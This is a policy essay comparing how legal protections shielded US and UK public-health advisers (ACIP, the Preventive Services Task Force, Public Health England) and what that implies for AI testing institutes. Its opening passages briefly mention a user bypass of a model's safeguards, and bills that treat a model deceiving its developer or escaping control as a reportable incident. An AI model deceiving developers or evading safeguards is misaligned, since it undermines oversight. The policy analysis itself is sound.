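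Other bills would grant different powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, as Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported in July. The FRONTIER Act would require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Theft of a model, deception of its developer and loss of control over it would count even if nobody was harmed. But a way for users to bypass the safeguards does not obviously fit any of these categories, so the duty might not have applied to Fable 5.

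### Where the comparison breaks down

A laboratory can determine whether a bottle of eye drops contains bacteria, and everyone agrees that it should contain none. AI testers have no equally settled measure. In June 2026, Anthropic and the government apparently looked at the same trick and disagreed about whether it mattered, which depended on how much more harm an attacker could do with Fable 5 than with another model.

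Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, are even harder to judge. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way, so a tester has to examine every step. The government's measure of cyber abilities under the June executive order is classified, so outside scientists may not be able to check it.

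The small number of leading AI developers also changes what powers a government needs. The CDC receives data from so many hospitals that it can lose a few and still track an epidemic, but an AI institute that loses access to one leading company may know nothing about the most dangerous model of the year. This makes a legal right to information more important for AI than for much of the CDC's work. But a handful of companies would be much easier to inspect than thousands of drug factories.

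Rules for so few companies can easily end up tailored to individual ones. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at Kessler's hearing that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied equally to all. The FDA also deals with companies one at a time, but a drug maker can compare how the agency treats it with hundreds of earlier cases.

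Recalls also work differently for AI models than for drugs. Anthropic switched off its models for everyone on the day the order arrived, which no drug company could do with bottles already in people's homes. But nobody can recall an open model such as Kimi K3 once people have copied it to their own computers, so for open models, testing before release matters more than any power to withdraw them.

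The need for secrecy is perhaps the hardest difference to deal with. When the CDC names a contaminated product, patients can throw it away and criminals learn very little, but a detailed report on how to defeat a model's safeguards could help an attacker before the company has fixed them. Testers can often publish the finding without the method, though attackers may still learn from even a short warning which model to try.

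The Federal Select Agent Program, a small part of the health system, already deals with this problem. Under it, the CDC and the Department of Agriculture regulate laboratories that hold germs and toxins such as anthrax and ricin. The laboratories must register, and inspectors can arrive without notice. The law protects much of the information about individual laboratories because a thief could use it, but the programme publishes yearly totals of inspections and of reported losses and accidental releases. An AI institute could likewise publish how many models it had tested and how many had serious faults, without naming the models or describing the faults.

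## Whether legal standing protected public health advisers

In June 2025 the American vaccine committee, ACIP, had more legal standing than either AI institute has ever had. Several federal laws named it, insurers had to cover the vaccines it recommended, and another law required a fair balance among its members. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members in one day. The disputes that followed tested several of the legal protections that people now propose for AI testers.

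### Seventeen dismissals

Kennedy, who had campaigned against vaccines for years, announced the dismissals in the Wall Street Journal on 9 June. He cited the members' financial ties to drug companies and said he wanted to restore public trust. Medical societies thought he wanted a committee that shared his views. Members already had to declare such ties and stay out of votes that affected them, so the ties alone don't explain why he dismissed all 17.

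No law protected the members from dismissal. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican doctor whose vote Kennedy needed, had told the Senate in February that Kennedy had promised to leave the committee as it was. Cassidy could not enforce the promise once the Senate had confirmed Kennedy.

Kennedy began naming new members two days after the dismissals. He also removed representatives of medical societies from the groups that reviewed evidence for the committee, calling them special interests. Several societies were already suing him over Covid vaccines, and they added the new committee to their case. The case went to Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston. Murphy (2026) described five changes to federal vaccine advice in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

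| Date | Change | Who decided | Result in court, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The CDC should stop recommending Covid vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women | Kennedy, without ACIP | Left alone |
| June 2025 | Flu vaccines should no longer contain the preservative thimerosal | The new ACIP | Suspended |
| September 2025 | Covid vaccination became an individual decision for patients and their doctors | The new ACIP | Suspended |
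| December 2025 | Hepatitis B vaccination became an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative | The new ACIP, by eight votes to three | Suspended |
| January 2026 | The number of routine childhood vaccinations fell from 17 to 11 | The acting CDC director, without ACIP | Suspended |

The largest change, in January, bypassed even the committee that Kennedy had chosen. President Trump had asked for a quick review of other countries' vaccine schedules, and the acting director then made the change on advice from the heads of three other health agencies.

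### The removal of Susan Monarez

An ACIP recommendation binds insurers only once the CDC's director adopts it, so a director who distrusted the new committee could have stopped its votes from taking effect. Susan Monarez, a government scientist, became director at the end of July 2025 and lost the post on 27 August.

Monarez told a Senate committee in September that Kennedy had demanded that she promise in advance to approve every ACIP recommendation, whatever the evidence, and that she dismiss career officials responsible for vaccine policy without cause. She said she refused both demands. Kennedy denied asking for advance approval but acknowledged demanding the dismissals. He said he asked her whether she was trustworthy, she said no, and he told her to resign. The White House said she did not support the president's agenda.

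Nobody has produced a record that settles what Kennedy said about the vaccine votes. But Kennedy confirmed part of her account, and her explanation makes more sense than a director volunteering that nobody should trust her. Jim O'Neill, Kennedy's deputy, became acting director, then adopted the committee's votes on Covid and hepatitis B and signed the January schedule.

Monarez was the first CDC director to need the Senate's approval, under a law passed in 2022. When the health department announced her departure, her lawyers replied that only the president could dismiss a Senate-confirmed official. The White House then said that he had done so, and the objection delayed her removal by only a few hours. The need for Senate approval also did not stop the administration from filling the post with acting directors, including O'Neill and, by February 2026, Jay Bhattacharya, who ran the National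 Institutes of Health.

At least three senior CDC officials resigned in protest on the day she was removed. This drew attention to the dispute but left fewer officials at the agency to oppose Kennedy's decisions.

### What the court stopped

On 16 March 2026 Murphy suspended the January schedule, 13 of Kennedy's appointments to ACIP and all the new committee's votes. The orders would last only while the case continued, but to issue them he had to find that the medical societies would probably win.

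The government argued that the childhood schedule was only a recommendation, which a court could not review. Murphy answered that it had legal consequences for insurers, Medicaid and doctors. Part of his evidence was a warning Kennedy gave in August 2025, on the day the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule. Kennedy said that doctors who departed from the CDC's list might lose their legal protection against claims for vaccine injuries.

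The government also claimed almost unlimited discretion over the vaccine schedule. Murphy asked its lawyer whether a court could review a CDC policy of sponsoring lunches at which people could catch measles. The lawyer said it could not. Murphy disagreed and held that the CDC had to at least consider ACIP's advice before changing the schedule, because Congress had tied so many benefits to that committee by name.

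Murphy objected to the new committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a committee's membership to be fairly balanced in its points of view and suited to its work. ACIP's charter calls for expertise in vaccines or immunization. He found that, even on the most generous reading, only six of the 15 members had any meaningful experience with vaccines. The rest included a psychiatrist and a pediatric cardiologist, who might be excellent in their own fields. The members had also been appointed without the usual screening.

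The ruling did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members. It also did not overturn the May 2025 directive, because later changes might have replaced it or it might never have been a final decision. The societies wrongly claimed that the judge had overturned the directive in their press release, the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026).

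The ruling helps explain why legal effect matters to advisers. If the schedule had bound nobody, the government would have had a much stronger argument that there was nothing for a court to review. An AI institute whose reports bind nobody would face that stronger argument if a minister suppressed one. The balance rule would not help the institute either, because that rule covers committees with outside members, not an office made up of federal employees.

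### A committee that cannot meet

ACIP has not met since December 2025. In June 2026 the government asked for a faster appeal, and its lawyers complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system" (Woodward and Zorn, 2026, *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*). The medical groups replied that the health department had itself delayed the appeal for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*.

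The groups had a point. The government waited until late April to appeal and didn't ask for permission to keep the committee working in the meantime. In *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, Siri, a lawyer who supports Kennedy's changes to the committee, argued that the government had hardly tried to win. It submitted no evidence of the members' qualifications and appealed only the suspension of their appointments. Even if it won the appeal, the old childhood schedule would stay in force and the new committee's votes would remain suspended.

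At the appeal hearing on 6 October, the government's lawyer, Matthew Zorn, said the ruling had stopped the committee from meeting because the courts might also block any new appointments. He said Kennedy wanted to "reconstitute the committee and get it back to work", according to Raymond (2026) in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. But experts cited in UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked* said nothing prevented Kennedy from appointing a new committee properly. Murphy had objected to members without relevant experience, and many people have such experience. The department finally invited nominations on 30 October, with a deadline of 31 December, Demasi reported in *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP*. The appeal was still undecided then.

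ACIP's old recommendations remain in place, but there is no committee to make new ones. In August 2026 the FDA approved a new kind of flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. Most private insurers do not have to pay for it without an ACIP recommendation. UA.News reported that if none comes by the end of the year, they will not have to pay until at least January 2029. Medicare already covers the vaccine because Congress wrote flu vaccines into the Medicare law instead of leaving coverage to a committee.

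### Why binding advice brought supervision

On 27 June 2025, 18 days after Kennedy dismissed the ACIP members, the Supreme Court ruled on a similar body, the Preventive Services Task Force. Its 16 volunteer members grade services such as cancer screening. Since 2010, most insurers have had to cover services graded A or B without charging patients. A Texas company that objected to paying argued that the members held their posts unlawfully because the Senate had not confirmed them.

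The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc* (2025) rejected the challenge by six votes to three. Its reasoning ran as follows:

1. Before 2010 the members only gave advice, so they were not "officers" in the constitutional sense.
2. Once their grades bound insurers, they exercised significant government authority, which made them officers.
3. A department head may appoint officers without the Senate only if they are "inferior" officers, whose work a Senate-confirmed superior directs and supervises.
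4. The health secretary appoints the members, and no law limits their removal, so he can dismiss them at will.
5. A grade takes at least a year to bind insurers. In that time the secretary can block it, or replace members who refuse to reconsider.
6. The members therefore have a superior, and their appointments are lawful.

The law calls the task force "independent" and says its members should be free of political pressure "to the extent practicable". The court held that this wording did not protect them from dismissal. It read "independent" mainly as freedom from undue influence by the members' own universities, hospitals and professional associations. According to BenefitsPRO (2025), Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought the ruling turned an independent body into one under the secretary's control.

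The secretary cannot order the task force to give a service an A or B grade, but he can appoint members who are likely to do so. The ruling kept screening free for millions of people by confirming that the secretary, a political appointee, has power over the experts who choose which screenings qualify.

### An AI institute with power over releases

*Braidwood* would very probably apply to an AI institute that could block a model's release. Its director would exercise at least as much authority over companies as the task force does over insurers. If the Commerce Secretary appointed the director, the Secretary would need enough control over the director to count as a superior, most obviously the power to reverse the director's decisions. Senate confirmation would remove that requirement, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could almost certainly dismiss the director.

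The court said that the task force's members were not officers while they merely advised, so *Braidwood* gives no reason why a minister must approve each report from an institute that only tests models and publishes the results. In American law, then, making advice more binding can bring more political control over the people who give it.

Congress could limit the damage by separating the test from the decision. One precedent in *Braidwood* concerned Coast Guard judges, whose superiors could not try to influence individual cases, though a higher court could reverse the results. Congress could similarly forbid the Secretary to interfere with a test but let him overrule its conclusion. If the law also required publication of the test and his reasons, he would have to reject the evidence publicly to release a dangerous model.

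There may be another way. The Regulatory Review's *Expert Officers Under Political Supervision* (2025) reports that the government first argued that the task force's members were mere employees whose grades the law made binding, much as regulations adopt standards written by private organisations. The government dropped the argument on appeal, so the court did not have to decide it. The argument might return under a law that barred agencies from buying any model with a failing score, but nobody could count on that.

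### A board between the president and the director

A November 2026 ruling shows that Congress can still make some dismissals difficult. A 2021 law bars anyone from removing the director of Voice of America, a government-funded broadcaster, without an advisory board's approval. Trump dismissed six of the board's seven members after returning to office. When officials tried to remove the director, Michael Abramowitz, in August 2025, there was no working board to approve it.

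A federal appeals court unanimously upheld an order blocking the removal of Voice of America's director. According to RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit in Voice of America* (2026), the judges reconciled this with *Slaughter* by reasoning that the president keeps ultimate control because he can remove the board's members, who can remove the director. Before that can happen, he may have to appoint new members and get the Senate to confirm them.

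Congress could give an AI institute's director the same protection, though the Supreme Court might yet reject it. This protection would help the director more than the institute. Abramowitz won the right to his job, but TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director* notes that the administration had put him and about 1,300 other employees on indefinite leave and sharply cut the broadcaster's work, leaving little of what he had been hired to run.

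### Public Health England and the JCVI

Public Health England was an executive agency of the health department, as the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) is now. In August 2020 its staff learned from a Sunday newspaper that ministers planned to abolish it. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, confirmed this two days later. He said Britain needed a single organisation for pandemics, and that he would merge the agency's work on infectious disease with the new testing service. Critics thought he was blaming officials for ministers' mistakes. Both explanations could be true, since the agency had struggled to expand testing but ministers had set its budget and priorities.

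The agency closed in autumn 2021, and Parliament did not have to vote on its abolition. Its work on infectious disease went to UKHSA, while much of its work on obesity, smoking and other causes of poor health moved into the department itself, closer to ministers.

Statutory status would have slowed the abolition of Public Health England but probably not prevented it. Its predecessor, the Health Protection Agency, had that status. Ministers announced the agency's abolition in 2010, Parliament passed the necessary act in 2012, and the agency closed in 2013. This took more than twice as long as abolishing Public Health England, partly because it was part of a much larger reorganisation of the health service.

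The JCVI, Britain's vaccine committee, survived both reorganisations. It has had a legal basis since 1981, and to abolish it ministers would also have to change a second law, which can oblige the health secretary to carry out its recommendations. No recent minister seems to have tried, so the strength of these protections is unknown. A minister can still sack a statutory committee's chair, as happened to David Nutt, who chaired another statutory committee.

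Politics probably protected the JCVI more than law did. The committee has a few part-time members and runs no testing centres or laboratories, so there is little to blame it for when a service fails. In December 2020 it advised on who should get Covid vaccines first, and the programme that followed was one of the government's few popular successes of the pandemic. Ministers had little reason to attack the committee, because it lent them credibility and seldom obstructed them. They could also go beyond its advice, as they did over vaccines for healthy teenagers.

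The UK AI institute has a weak legal position, as Public Health England did, but it mostly produces advice, like the JCVI. If ministers also made it responsible for running a service that could fail in public, it would become easier to blame and perhaps to abolish.

### Replacement advice from states and doctors

American doctors and states acted without waiting for the courts. The American Academy of Pediatrics kept recommending Covid vaccines for the youngest children after the CDC stopped doing so. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint vaccine advice, and several north-eastern states set up a similar group. Dowling (2026) reported in *RFK Jr.’s Changes to Vaccine Schedule, Advisers Paused by Judge* that more than a dozen states filed their own lawsuit in February 2026.

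Insurers also helped. Their trade group, AHIP, says its members will keep covering all ACIP-recommended vaccines without charge until the end of 2027, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. Insurers have a financial reason to do so, since vaccines usually cost less than treating the diseases they prevent. But the pledge is voluntary and does not cover new products that ACIP has never recommended.

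The outside bodies could replace ACIP's advice much more easily than its legal effects. By December 2025, eight states required insurers to cover vaccines beyond the federal minimum. Those laws do not apply to self-insured employers' plans, which cover about two-thirds of people with insurance through work. In some states, pharmacists may give only vaccines that ACIP has recommended. No medical society can add a vaccine to the federal programme for poor children.

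The replacement advice people received also depended on where they lived. Florida announced in September 2025 that it wanted to end all school vaccine requirements, while the western states were trying to preserve the old recommendations. Outside bodies also have their own interests. The Defender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*, published by an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to lead, points out that the Academy receives money from several vaccine manufacturers. The source is partisan, but Kennedy had used the same objection to justify dismissing ACIP.

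Doctors could write their own vaccine schedules quickly because the main studies are public. Outside AI testers usually need a company's permission to examine an unreleased model, so they could not replace a silenced institute as easily. Large customers might follow the insurers' example. If they refused to buy models without an outside test, companies would have a reason to give testers access even when no law required it.

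### Which protections held

The most effective laws required the government to do something specific and allowed someone to sue if it didn't. Medicare covers the new flu vaccine because Congress named flu vaccines in the law. Abramowitz kept his post because officials needed a particular board's approval to remove him and did not have it. The statutes naming ACIP have kept the old childhood vaccine schedule in force so far, although a higher court could still reverse Murphy's ruling.

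The rule on balanced membership gave mostly temporary protection. An order under the rule took nine months, and several of the new committee's votes had taken effect by then. Kennedy could satisfy the rule by appointing qualified people who broadly agree with him. The Health Protection Agency's statute also delayed the agency's closure but did not prevent it.

General promises of independence gave advisers little protection. Being called "independent" gave the task force's members no security, Senate confirmation did not keep Monarez in office, and Public Health England had no law of its own to protect it. ACIP's legal importance may even have made it a more attractive target, because whoever controlled its votes could change what insurers paid for.

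H.R. 9363 would establish the US AI institute in law but give it few duties that outsiders could enforce. If Congress requires the institute to publish its tests, it should also specify who may sue if the institute fails to publish a report.
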